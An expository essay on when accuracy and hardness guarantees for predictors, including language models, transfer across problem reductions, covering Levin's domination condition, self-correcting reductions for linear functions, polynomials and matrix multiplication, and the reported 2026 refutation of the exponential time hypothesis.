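# Transferring guarantees about predictors across problem reductions and reformulated queries

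## What does it mean for a guarantee about a predictor to carry over to another task?

A guarantee about a predictor is a statement of how well a procedure answers questions of a given kind. It can be measured, as when an examiner finds that a language model gets 95% of a set of logic puzzles right, or proved, as when a mathematician shows that an algorithm errs on at most one input in a thousand. The guarantee carries over, or transfers, if it also holds for another kind of question or for the same questions worded differently.

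Theorists of computation and machine learning study transfer by proving results about a predictor that receives a new question only after someone has translated it into the original kind of question. Researchers who test language models mostly give the model the new question untranslated, and the theorems do not cover that practice.

### Tasks, reductions and reformulations

A predictor is any procedure that takes a question and returns an answer or a probability, such as a ten-line program, a weather model or a large language model. A task consists of a probability distribution over questions, the correct answer to each, and a measure of error. In *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of how algorithms perform on typical inputs, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) likewise pair a problem with its distribution and call the pair a distributional problem.

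One standard problem, 3-SAT, shows why the distribution belongs in the definition. A 3-SAT question is a list of conditions, each offering up to three alternatives, and it asks whether all the conditions can hold at once. Say a host has three possible guests and two conditions:

- Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cara comes.
- Ann stays away, or Ben comes, or Cara stays away.

Inviting Ann alone satisfies both, so the answer is yes. With a hundred guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible guest lists, too many to check one by one. For random questions, the answer depends heavily on the number of conditions per variable (here, per guest). In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) generated formulas with 75 variables. Nearly all of them have a solution at 3.5 conditions per variable and almost none do at 5.5, with the switch at around 4.26. A predictor that always answers "yes" is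 therefore nearly perfect at 3.5 and nearly always wrong at 5.5, though both tasks are 3-SAT.

Vertex cover looks like a different subject. Given a network of nodes and links and a number k, it asks whether some k nodes touch every link, as when k guards at the junctions of a building must watch every corridor. Yet a short recipe, which Nirkhe (2026), in *NP completeness III*, presents in a set of lecture slides, turns any 3-SAT question into a vertex cover question with the same answer:

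1. For each condition, draw three nodes, one per alternative, and link them in a triangle.
2. Link every pair of nodes that contradict each other, such as "Ann comes" and "Ann stays away".
3. Set k to twice the number of conditions.

The host's two conditions become six nodes and eight links, with k = 4. If a guest list works, at least one alternative in each condition is true, so we can build a cover by leaving one true node out of each triangle and including the other two. Those two nodes touch all three sides of the triangle. A link between contradictory nodes is also touched, because both its ends would be left out only if both were true, which is impossible. With Ann alone invited, the nodes left out are "Ann comes" and "Cara stays away", and the remaining four touch all eight links.

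Conversely, any cover of the permitted size gives a way to satisfy every condition. Every triangle needs at least two nodes in the cover, so a cover of that size leaves out exactly one node per triangle. The left-out alternatives can all be true together, because if two of them contradicted each other, the cover would miss the link between them. Making them all true satisfies every condition.

Such a recipe is called a reduction. It turns each question of a task B into one or more questions of a task A whose answers settle the original question. Here B is 3-SAT and A is vertex cover. Some reductions need several questions. The one-against-all method, the standard example in *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015), turns "which of ten digits does this picture show?" into ten yes-or-no questions, one per digit.

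A reformulation is a more modest change than a reduction. It changes the wording or representation of a question, and either preserves the correct answer or alters it in a known way. Renaming the guests or reordering the conditions preserves the answer, while asking "will it stay dry?" instead of "will it rain?" changes the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.2. The boundary between reformulations and reductions is not sharp. For example, Zhang and colleagues treat the network as another representation of the formula it came from.

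### Four kinds of guarantee

The simplest guarantee is a bound on the error rate, the fraction of questions from the task that the predictor gets wrong. This bound doesn't compare the predictor's performance with what is achievable on the task. A 30% error rate is poor for arithmetic but unachievable for predicting coin tosses.

Beygelzimer and colleagues define regret as a predictor's loss (its score on the measure of error) minus the smallest loss any predictor could achieve on the same problem. Zero regret means the remaining mistakes come from chance.

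The Brier score is a common measure of error for predictors that return probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Calibration is a separate property. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases.

An invented example with ten days of rain forecasts shows how these differ. It rains on four of the five days that start cloudy and on one of the five that start clear. A graded forecaster says 0.8 on cloudy mornings and 0.2 on clear ones, a fifty-fifty forecaster always says 0.5, and an all-or-nothing forecaster says 1 or 0. Each cell gives the forecast and its squared difference per day.

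| Days | Outcome | Graded | Fifty-fifty | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cloudy | rain (1) | 0.8 → 0.04 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 1 → 0 |
| 1 cloudy | dry (0) | 0.8 → 0.64 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 1 → 1 |
| 1 clear | rain (1) | 0.2 → 0.64 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0 → 1 |
| 4 clear | dry (0) | 0.2 → 0.04 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0 → 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| **Calibrated?** | | yes | yes | no |

The fifty-fifty forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on five of the ten days, but it has the worst score. Even the all-or-nothing forecaster, which is uncalibrated, scores better. If a forecast above 0.5 counts as "rain", the graded and all-or-nothing forecasters have the same error rate, two days in ten. So one kind of guarantee can hold, or carry over, while another fails.

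Regret explains the differences in score. Suppose the true chance of rain really is 0.8 on cloudy days and 0.2 on clear ones. A forecaster who states f when the true chance is p has an expected squared difference of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is noise that no forecaster can remove, and it equals 0.16 on both kinds of day. The term (f − p)² is the regret, using the formula Beygelzimer and colleagues derive for squared loss. It is 0 for the graded forecaster, 0.3² = 0.09 for the fifty-fifty one and 0.2² = 0.04 for the all-or-nothing one, and these values equal the gaps in the table. Ten days are far too few to establish any of this in practice. Even when the true chance is 0.8, exactly four of five such days will be wet only about 41% of the time.

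The remaining guarantee is that no predictor with the same computing resources does better, or at least not noticeably better. This can hold even when regret is large. Every 3-SAT question has a definite answer, so a predictor with unlimited time can reach a Brier score of 0. Suppose half the formulas in a task have a solution, and a predictor has time to read each formula but not to search for a solution. It may be unable to improve on answering 0.5 every time. Its score is then 0.25, all of which is regret, even though no other predictor with the same resources does better.

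New mathematics can change what counts as feasible. The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the hypothesis is false. The new algorithm's exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n), which is slower than n, but the running time is still far from polynomial. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory, so it doesn't change what anyone can compute in practice.

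### The composed predictor and the direct query

Suppose the host has no method for 3-SAT but does have a good predictor for vertex cover. The host can draw the network, give it to the predictor and read the answer back as an answer about guests. Together, these steps form a predictor for 3-SAT, which Bogdanov and Trevisan write as A′(f(x)), where x is the original question, f the translation and A′ the predictor for the other task. The composed predictor fails only when A′ gets f(x) wrong, so its error rate stays low provided f does not translate too many questions into ones that A′ gets wrong.

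This argument doesn't depend on how A′ works. Erickson (2016), in *Recursion*, a textbook chapter on algorithms, makes this a rule of design. The designer treats the solver for the other problem as a black box and may assume only that it solves that problem correctly.

A direct query skips the translation and gives the host's conditions to the vertex cover predictor unchanged. An ordinary program for networks would return an error message, but a language model accepts any text and returns a fluent answer, so it is easy to overlook that the guarantee doesn't cover that answer. Suppose a model answers every vertex cover question correctly and returns "yes" to any question without a network in it. The composed predictor built on it is then always right about 3-SAT, but if we ask the model directly about guests, it is wrong whenever no guest list works. A theorem that assumes only the vertex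 cover guarantee therefore cannot rule out wrong answers to direct queries.

The direct query may still do well, but that has to be measured. A pipeline that translates a practical problem into 3-SAT formulas, decides them and maps the result back cannot succeed more often than its 3-SAT step. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that handles such problems faithfully increasingly resembles this pipeline, so its 3-SAT performance should cap its performance elsewhere. They call the argument informal, and its weak point is the assumed resemblance, since a model need not solve the problem that way. For example, a timetable may put two classes in the only laboratory at nine o'clock. A reader would spot this clash at once, but it would be hard to find among hundreds of clauses after translation, so the direct query could beat the pipeline.

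Their own experiment shows that the two uses of a model can differ in accuracy. They converted formulas into vertex cover questions with the standard reduction and gave both versions to the same models. Because the researchers did the converting, a model's answer to a vertex cover question is also the composed predictor's answer about the original formula. The models did better when asked about the formulas directly.

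If the model itself translates the problem, the theorem applies only if the translation is correct. A single miswritten condition can change the answer.

### The direction rule

If B reduces to A, success on A carries over to B, and difficulty carries over in the opposite direction, from B to A. The second claim follows from the first, because a fast method for A combined with a fast translation would give a fast method for B. So if B has no fast method, neither does A.

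OpenDSA's *Reductions*, a module of an online textbook, adds running times to both halves. If translating a question of size n takes time g(n) and A takes time h(n), then B takes at most about g(n) + h(n). If B needs at least f(n), and g(n) grows more slowly than f(n), then A needs at least f(n) too. The module's example reduces sorting to pairing, which matches the smallest items in two lists, then the next smallest, and so on. Pairing a list with the numbers 1 to n gives every item its rank, which sorts the list. The translation takes time proportional to n and sorting takes on the order of n log n, so pairing cannot be faster than n log n.

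To prove a problem hard, one reduces a known hard problem to it, though most people expect the opposite, according to lecture notes from the University of Illinois. OpenDSA's *NP-Completeness Proofs* points out that reducing a new problem to a known hard one shows only that there is a hard way to solve the new one. For example, one could encode "is 7 greater than 5?" as a huge vertex cover question, but comparing numbers would still be easy. By the same rule, the triangle recipe carries success from vertex cover to 3-SAT, but not from 3-SAT to vertex cover. A reduction from vertex cover to 3-SAT also exists, but it is a different procedure and produces different formulas.

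An algorithm's speed carries over to another problem only if translating that problem doesn't make it too large. Subset Sum (do some of these numbers add up to a given total?) and Traveling Salesman (what is the shortest round trip?) both reduce to 3-SAT. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity that the new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't give a faster way to solve either, because the reductions create too many variables. If a trip with n cities became a formula with n² variables, for instance, a running time somewhat below 2^(n²) would still be far longer than the 2ⁿ of existing methods.

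The same result shows that when a premise about difficulty fails, conclusions derived from it lose their proof. Researchers had used the failed premise, the exponential time hypothesis, to derive that finding a large clique (a group of nodes all linked to one another) takes exponential time. That conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but it now needs another proof.

### Why evaluators face the question

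An evaluator can test a predictor on only a sample of questions, usually in one format. Zhang and colleagues used 70 pairs of formulas for each problem size, all in logical notation and under one fixed prompt. Someone drawing up a staff rota would describe their own constraints in ordinary prose. Sampling theory can support conclusions about other formulas from the same generator, but it doesn't cover the rota, which differs in both wording and task.

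The theorems also apply least often where people rely on models most. Encoding a real problem for a conventional solver means choosing abstractions, checking that the encoding captures what the user meant, and debugging it. Zhang and colleagues say that people turn to language models partly to avoid this work. So the typical user queries the model directly, because the translation that a theorem would require takes a lot of work.

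Some tasks have no answer key yet, such as forecasting next year's election. Zhang and colleagues could grade every reply because MiniSat, a conventional solver, had already determined whether each formula had a solution. Even on 3-SAT, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no comparably short check is known, in general, for the claim that no solution exists. An evaluator without an answer key can try to borrow a guarantee from a related task that has one, or can check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives a 0.8 chance of rain tomorrow and a 0.4 chance of a dry day has made a mistake regardless of the weather, because the two probabilities should sum to 1.

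## When does a low error rate carry over to a problem that reduces to the tested one?

A predictor for task B that translates each question into one for task A fails only when the predictor for A gets the translated question wrong. But the translation may produce those questions far more often than A's own distribution does, so a predictor with a tiny error rate on A can do badly on B. In 1986, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a condition that limits this increase in error.

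### Levin's condition

Levin's argument starts from the set of bad questions, those on which the predictor for A fails. Failing can mean giving a wrong answer, taking too long or answering "don't know". The argument applies to every kind of failure because it uses only the fact that bad questions are rare under A's distribution.

Write D for the distribution of B questions of size n, D′ for the distribution of A questions, and f for the translation. In Bogdanov and Trevisan's definition, f must run in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of n) and satisfy two conditions:

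- **Correctness.** The answer to x is yes exactly when the answer to f(x) is yes.
- **Domination.** For every A question y, the B questions that f turns into y have a total probability of at most p(n)·D′(y), where p is a polynomial.

The second condition uses a total because several B questions can become the same A question. If B has 100 equally likely questions and f turns 30 of them into y, then y comes up 30% of the time, even though each original question comes up only 1% of the time.

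The smallest factor that satisfies the inequality is called the domination constant. It is fixed for questions of a given size n but may grow with n. If f produces even one question that never occurs in A, no finite factor is large enough. It does no harm for A to contain any number of questions that f never produces.

### The proof, line by line

Lemma 18 of the survey shows that a good average-case algorithm for A yields one for B. In the proof, such an algorithm never answers wrongly but sometimes returns "don't know". Its user can choose any failure rate δ above zero, but the algorithm takes longer to run when δ is smaller. To reach a failure rate of δ on B, we translate the B question into an A question and run the algorithm for A at failure rate δ/p. Let Bad be the set of A questions on which it then returns "don't know".

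1. Pr[failure on B] = Σ D(x) over all x with f(x) in Bad. The translation is correct, so the composed algorithm fails only when f(x) is a bad question.
2. This equals Σ over y in Bad of the total probability of all x with f(x) = y. We have only grouped the B questions by their translations.
3. This is at most Σ p·D′(y) over y in Bad, because domination limits each group.
4. This equals p·D′(Bad), which is p times the failure rate on A.
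5. This is at most p·(δ/p) = δ, because we set the failure rate on A to δ/p.

The same five lines work if Bad contains the questions that the algorithm answers wrongly.

A language model usually has no setting that lowers its error rate. If its error rate on A is fixed at ε, the first four lines still hold and give an error rate of at most p·ε on B. The lemma covers algorithms whose failure rate is adjustable or shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial, because those rates can stay small after being multiplied by p(n). With a fixed error rate of 1%, the bound reaches 100% once p is 100.

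### A bound that can be reached

Suppose A has 1,000 equally likely questions and a predictor gets 10 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. B's questions translate into only 20 of A's questions, each equally often. Each of those 20 has probability 1/1,000 in A and 1/20 after translation, so the domination constant is 50. By the lemma, the error rate on B is at most 50 × 1% = 50%.

If all 10 wrong answers fall among the 20 questions, the composed predictor is wrong on exactly half of B, so no better bound is possible from the error rate and the constant alone. If none fall there, it is never wrong on B. If the 10 mistakes were scattered at random over A, the expected error rate on B would be 1%, and the chance of all 10 falling among the 20 questions would be below one in 10¹⁸.

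Mistakes are rarely scattered at random, though, and translated questions tend to look alike. The reduction from 3-SAT to vertex cover, for example, always produces a network built from triangles. If a host has five guests and ten conditions, each naming three different guests, there are 80 possible conditions and so 80¹⁰ (about 2⁶³) possible lists of ten. Each list becomes a network with 30 nodes. Suppose the vertex cover predictor was tested on random 30-node networks, with a fair coin toss deciding each of the 435 possible links. Each network then had probability 2⁻⁴³⁵ in the test. However the lists are drawn, at least one network is more than 2³⁷¹ times as likely to appear as a translated question as it was in the test.

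Even if the predictor got every triangle network wrong, these mistakes would add less than 2⁻³⁷¹ to its measured error rate. So although the recipe is correct, a very low error rate on random networks guarantees nothing about the host's questions. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by testing models on the translated networks, where the constant is 1.

The proof also works for any nonnegative measure of error, such as the Brier score, provided the translation preserves the outcome. It doesn't work for calibration, because changing the mix of questions can make a calibrated predictor miscalibrated even when the constant is small.

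### Reductions that ask several questions

Some reductions turn one B question into q questions of A and need every answer to be right. Suppose that each of the q questions, taken by itself, has a domination constant of at most c. The predictor then answers each one wrongly with probability at most c·ε, where ε is its error rate on A. The probability of at least one wrong answer is at most the sum of these probabilities, so the error rate on B is at most q·c·ε. With an error rate of 0.1% on A, ten questions and a constant of 5, the bound is 5%.

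The error rate on task B can depend on where the predictor's mistakes on task A fall. Suppose 1,000 railway stations form a ring. Task A asks whether a given station is open, and task B asks how many of three consecutive stations are open. The first station in each B question is chosen uniformly at random, so each of the three A questions used to answer it is also spread evenly over the ring, and c = 1. If the predictor for A is wrong about ten stations that are far apart, each one makes three B counts wrong, so 30 of the 1,000 counts are wrong and the error rate reaches the bound of 3%. If the ten stations are consecutive, at most 12 counts are wrong.

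The bound also holds if the reduction chooses later questions based on earlier answers. In that case, c must describe the questions the reduction asks while every answer so far has been right, because the first mistake always occurs on one of these.

### Why the encoding matters

How we write a question down can matter a great deal in average-case theory, though it hardly matters in worst-case theory, where a guarantee must cover every input. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention that duplicating an input looks harmless but can considerably alter a distribution.

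Suppose B's questions are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the translation repeats each string twice in a row. This doubles the question's length, which is no obstacle in the worst case. But if A's distribution is uniform over all strings of 2n bits, each doubled string has probability 2⁻²ⁿ in A and 2⁻ⁿ among B's translated questions, so the domination constant is 2ⁿ. For n = 20, doubled strings make up about one in a million of A's questions, so a predictor with an error rate of about one in a million on A can be wrong on every question in B.

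This makes it easy to construct a task that is nearly trivial on average even though a hard problem reduces to it. Suppose the correct answer in A is "no" for every string that is not doubled, and for a doubled string it is the answer to the B question it repeats. Then a predictor that always says "no" is almost perfect on A, however hard B is.

*On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2007) examines a definition that other researchers had used to argue that manipulating elections is easy on average. It proves that, under the definition's three basic conditions, every NP-hard problem reduces to one that a fast heuristic solves on most inputs. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose yes answers have proofs that are quick to check.) An ordinary reduction without domination therefore carries no average-case guarantee.

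Bogdanov and Trevisan choose their encodings so that a random string has a reasonable chance of being a valid question. To write several strings one after another, they put the length of each string in front of it, writing each binary digit of the length twice and adding 01 as an end mark. For a string of 1,000 bits this takes 22 extra bits, which lowers its probability by a factor of about 4 million. The theory allows this loss because it is polynomial, growing roughly with the square of the length, but it is too large for an evaluator with a fixed error rate.

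### How compression restores domination

Every NP problem reduces to bounded halting. Each bounded halting question consists of a program that may make guesses, an input and a number of steps t. The task is to decide whether some series of guesses makes the program accept the input within t steps. The usual reduction pairs the original question x with a program that guesses a proof and checks it.

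That reduction satisfies correctness, but domination fails if B makes some questions much more likely than others. Suppose B gives one 20-bit string a probability of 1/8. Its probability under the uniform distribution over 20-bit strings is 2⁻²⁰, so the string is 131,072 times as likely under B. Levin's completeness theorem, which makes bounded halting with uniformly random inputs a hardest problem on average, needs a translation that satisfies domination even in such cases.

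The proof in the survey compresses x first, giving likely strings short codes:

1. Arrange all strings of the given length in alphabetical order along a line from 0 to 1, and give each a stretch as long as its probability.
2. Write the two ends of x's stretch as binary fractions. The digits that both share at the start become the code for x.
3. If x is so unlikely that this would not shorten it, keep x as it is. One extra bit in front records which method was used.

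Two ends 1/8 apart share at most three digits, so the code for the likely string has at most four bits. Random bits match a four-bit code with probability 1/16, and the string is now at most twice as likely in B as in a uniform distribution. The same factor of two holds for every other string. No two strings get the same code, because each stretch contains the midpoint of the interval defined by its shared digits, and only one stretch can contain that point.

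The program in the bounded halting question then has to decompress the code before it checks a proof, which doesn't change the answer. Writing down the lengths adds another polynomial factor. The program is also part of the question, and a random question contains a particular program of ℓ bits only about once in ℓ²·2^ℓ cases. The factor ℓ²·2^ℓ doesn't grow with n, so the theorem holds, but for a program of 1,000 bits it exceeds 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem describes what happens as questions grow, and it gives no usable error bound for a real predictor.

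Compression also requires us to quickly compute where each stretch begins and ends. We cannot do this for the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a few random bits into many random-looking ones. Impagliazzo and Levin later extended the theorem to every distribution that a fast program can sample from. Extending it to all distributions would be far harder. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that if the theorem held for all distributions, a good average-case algorithm for bounded halting would imply P = NP, meaning that every NP problem has a fast algorithm that works on every input.

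Bounded halting is an artificial problem. The survey, which is about twenty years old, describes applying the theory to natural problems with natural distributions as an open question. It reports no hardness result based on this theory for random 3-SAT, for example.

### What a guarantee for every input loses instead

If an algorithm for A is right on every question, the set Bad is empty. The bound on the error rate for B is then zero whatever the domination constant, and the triangle recipe and the doubled strings cause no errors. The reduction can still increase the running time, because the translated question may be much larger than the original.

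Sometimes a guarantee carries over in full. The maximum leaf problem asks for a tree that connects all n nodes of a network and has as many end points as possible. The connected dominating set problem asks for the smallest connected group of nodes such that every other node is linked to the group. Gaspers (2026), in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, uses the fact that the largest number of end points is n minus the size of the smallest such group. Both problems concern the same network, so one algorithm solves both in about 1.6991ⁿ time.

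If a reduction turns a question of size n into one of size nᵇ, and the algorithm for A takes time 2^(N^α) on questions of size N, then the composed algorithm takes time 2^(n^(αb)). This is faster than searching through 2ⁿ candidates only if α < 1/b. If the reduction squares the size, for example, α must be below 1/2.

### Which problems inherit the faster 3-SAT algorithm

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 is a good test of this rule. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second proof alongside OpenAI's. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the result has a machine-checked version in the proof language Lean. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, as reported by Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

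The new algorithm's exponent, n·log log n/√(log n) up to a constant, depends only on the number of variables n. The number of conditions affects the running time only by a polynomial factor. The gain therefore carries over to any problem that we can write as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to n, even if the formula has many more conditions.

Vertex cover passes this test. We use one variable per node to record whether the node is in the cover, and one condition per link to require at least one of its ends to be in the cover. A chain of binary additions then checks that the cover has at most k nodes, using a number of extra variables proportional to n. So vertex cover on n nodes also has an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

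Even a slightly larger encoding can erase the gain from a faster algorithm. To describe a round trip through n cities, we could give each city's position in binary, which takes about n·log₂ n variables. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so we take n = 2¹³¹⁰⁷². Ignoring the constant in the running-time formula, the algorithm reduces the running time's exponent for n variables to about 0.05n. But the encoding has 131,072 times as many variables, so the exponent becomes about 6,000n. Existing methods for the round trip have an exponent of only about n.

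A reduction that squares the size does even worse. The factor log log n/√(log n) shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of n, so the new algorithm still has α = 1 in the rule above, as exhaustive search does. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that faster algorithms for all of NP would require 3-SAT to have an exponent smaller than every fixed power of n, and the new algorithm's exponent is far larger than that.

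### What happens to the hardness results

Researchers used the hypothesis mainly to prove that other problems are hard, by reducing 3-SAT to them. A faster 3-SAT algorithm would leave those hardness results unproven but wouldn't refute them, because reductions in that direction don't turn it into faster algorithms for the other problems.

One of Fortnow's examples is the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether two of n given lists of zeros and ones have no 1 in the same place. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps. The belief that no method is substantially faster was based on a stronger version of the hypothesis, and refuting the hypothesis refuted that version too. The refutation still doesn't provide a better method than comparing pairs.

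A hardness result becomes false, not just unproved, if the problem also reduces back to 3-SAT without growing too much. One example is the claim that finding a large clique in a network of n nodes takes exponential time. If we unlink every linked pair of nodes and link every unlinked pair, the nodes outside a clique form a vertex cover of the new network. The faster algorithm for vertex cover can therefore also find large cliques, so the claim is false.

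Many of the other results still hold in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the satisfiability hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. SH implies that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this, because it shrinks the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of n.

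Brunner and colleagues prove that a reduction from 3-SAT still yields a hardness result under SH, and that the strength of this result depends on how much the reduction enlarges the question. In the table, s is the number of variables plus conditions in the 3-SAT formula, and n is the size of the translated question. The last two columns give the running times that each hypothesis excludes, ignoring polynomial factors. The notation o(n) means any function that grows more slowly than n.

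| Problem | Size after translation | Excluded under the exponential time hypothesis | Excluded under SH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | proportional to s | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Planar 3-SAT (the formula can be drawn without crossing lines) | s² | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Terrain guarding (placing guards who can see a whole skyline) | s³ | 2^o(n^(1/3)) | 2^(n^(1/3−ε)) |

The exponents in the last column are only slightly smaller than before. However, SH is unproved. A proof of SH would also prove that P ≠ NP, while a 3-SAT algorithm with running time 2^(n^0.99) would refute SH.

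## Can success on most inputs be turned into success on every input?

A program that is right on 95% of inputs may still be wrong every time on the one input a user cares about. *Quantum Worst-Case to Average-Case Reduction for Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2025) points out that running it again may not help, because its failures may be tied to particular inputs. For some problems, though, we can compute the answer at any input from the program's answers at random inputs, where it is usually right. Theorists call these problems random self-reducible and the procedure a self-corrector.

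### Hiding the question behind a random number

The simplest case is a linear function, one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose f multiplies a number from 0 to 99 by 37 and keeps the last two digits, so that all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A program P computes f correctly except on the five inputs from 20 to 24. To find f(22) anyway:

1. Pick a number r from 0 to 99 at random.
2. Ask P for its answers at 22 + r and at r.
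3. Compute P(22 + r) − P(r).

If r is 50, P returns 64 for input 72 and 50 for input 50. The difference is 14, which is correct because 37 × 22 = 814.

A trial can fail only if r or 22 + r is from 20 to 24. This is true of ten of the 100 possible values of r, so the failure probability is at most 10%. The same bound holds for every x, because x + r and r are each uniformly random when taken alone. In the notation for reductions that use several questions, q = 2 and c = 1, so the bound is again q·c·ε. But here task B can consist of a single question, x.

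We can then repeat the trial with fresh random numbers and take the majority answer. With 11 trials, the majority can be wrong only if at least six fail, which has a probability of about 0.03%. This takes 22 calls to P. Majority voting works whenever P's error rate is below 25%, because each trial is then right more than half the time. Someone still has to establish that error rate, with an answer key or by testing whether P is nearly linear.

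*Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) gives the general definition. A random self-reduction has query functions, which turn x and some random bits into new inputs, and a recovery function, which combines the answers into f(x). Each query must be uniformly distributed whatever x is, but the queries may depend on each other. In the example, the two queries always differ by 22, but neither reveals anything about 22 by itself.

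Engineers can use the same technique against deliberate attacks. An attacker with physical access to a chip can disturb its voltage to cause errors, or measure its power consumption to learn a secret key. Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, replaced operations such as modular multiplication with masked versions and majority votes. This reduced leakage through power consumption by two orders of magnitude.

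### Polynomials and the permanent

Self-correction also works for polynomials, which multiply and add their variables. The degree d is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term. We again pick a random r, but now ask for the values at x + r, x + 2r, x + 3r and so on. Along this line, f is a polynomial of degree at most d in the single number t that multiplies r. Any d + 1 values determine such a polynomial, so we can work out its value at t = 0, which is f(x). For d = 2 the formula is

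f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

To square 5 with r = 2, for example, we compute 3 × 49 − 3 × 81 + 121 = 25.

Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that this works in any finite number system (such as arithmetic modulo a prime) with more than d + 1 elements. A trial uses d + 1 random inputs, so it fails with probability at most (d + 1)ε. Majority voting therefore works for error rates below 1/(2(d + 1)), which is 17% for d = 2 and 0.5% for d = 100.

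One of Lipton's examples was the permanent. To compute it for a square table of numbers, we choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all possible choices. If the entries are 1 where a worker can do a job and 0 elsewhere, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. The permanent of an n × n table is a polynomial of degree n in the entries. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) shows that if a program has an error rate of 1/(3n) on random tables, each trial succeeds with probability at least 2/3 − 1/(3n). So a fast program that is right on 99.7% of random 100 × 100 tables would give us a fast randomized program for every such table.

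Nobody knows a fast program that computes the permanent, either on most inputs or on every input. Computing it is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof that polynomial-size algebraic circuits, which use only additions and multiplications, cannot compute the permanent. The proof doesn't settle whether ordinary programs can compute it quickly.

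Querying P at more points lets self-correction tolerate far more errors. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so at most one can fit more than (k + d)/2 of k answers. With d = 10, using only 11 points requires all 11 answers to be right, while using k = 100 points requires only 56 right answers, wherever the 44 wrong ones fall. If P errs on 20% of inputs, we expect 20 wrong answers out of 100. The chance of 45 or more is at most 20/45, or about 44%, so taking the majority result over repeated trials still works.

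As k grows, the tolerable error rate approaches 25%. Replacing the line with a random curve spreads the errors more evenly. *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdős-Rényi Hypergraphs* (Boix-Adserà, Brennan and Bresler, 2020) cites methods that need P to be right on only slightly more than half of all inputs, provided the number system is at least 20 times as large as the degree. If P were right on exactly half, its answers could fit two different polynomials equally well.

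These error rates are for uniformly random inputs, which may not be the inputs anyone cares about. For example, the number of cliques of a given size in a network is a polynomial whose variables are 1 where there is a link and 0 where there isn't. Masking turns those variables into arbitrary numbers, so the queries are no longer networks. Boix-Adserà and colleagues solve this by splitting each masked query into a weighted sum of ordinary random networks, but they then need many right answers to recover one value. In networks where each link has a fixed probability, the program's error rate must be below one over a power of log n. An earlier reduction by Goldreich and Rothblum works even with a program that is almost always wrong, but its networks come from an artificial distribution.

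### Starting from a program that is usually wrong

If we can check answers, we need only one correct answer rather than a majority. For example, the discrete logarithm problem, which is used in cryptography, is to find which power of a number g equals a given number h in modular arithmetic. For each attempt, we multiply h by gʳ for a random r, which gives a random input and adds r to the answer. We then subtract r from the program's output and check the result by raising g to that power. A program that succeeds on only 1% of inputs can therefore find any given logarithm within 500 attempts with a probability above 99%.

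Matrix multiplication is harder, because the standard self-correction needs four right answers at once. For random matrices X and Y,

AB = (A + X)(B + Y) − (A + X)Y − X(B + Y) + XY,

and each product on the right has a uniformly random pair of factors. Freivalds's test checks a proposed product D by comparing Dw with A(Bw) for a random vector w, which is much faster than multiplying the matrices. The four answers are sure to be right together some of the time only if the success rate is above 3/4.

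This method can fail every time if the program it relies on has a success rate of 1%. Suppose a program that multiplies matrices modulo 101 is right only when the top-left entry of the first factor is 0. If that entry of A is 5, it can't be 0 in both A + X and X, so at least one of the four answers is always wrong.

*Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues, 2022) overcomes this barrier for arithmetic modulo a prime. Its reduction turns a program with any success rate α into one that is right on every pair of matrices with high probability. If the prime is at least 2/α, the running time grows by a factor of about 1/α⁴. For smaller primes, the factor is exponential in the fifth power of log(1/α).

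Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026), in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, reduce the factor to about 1/α for every finite field. For α = 1%, and ignoring constants, that is 100 instead of 100 million. Their method changes A and B in small random steps:

1. Add to each matrix a random matrix of rank one (a column of numbers times a row). This changes the product in a way that is quick to compute.
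2. Ask the program for the new product and subtract the accumulated change.
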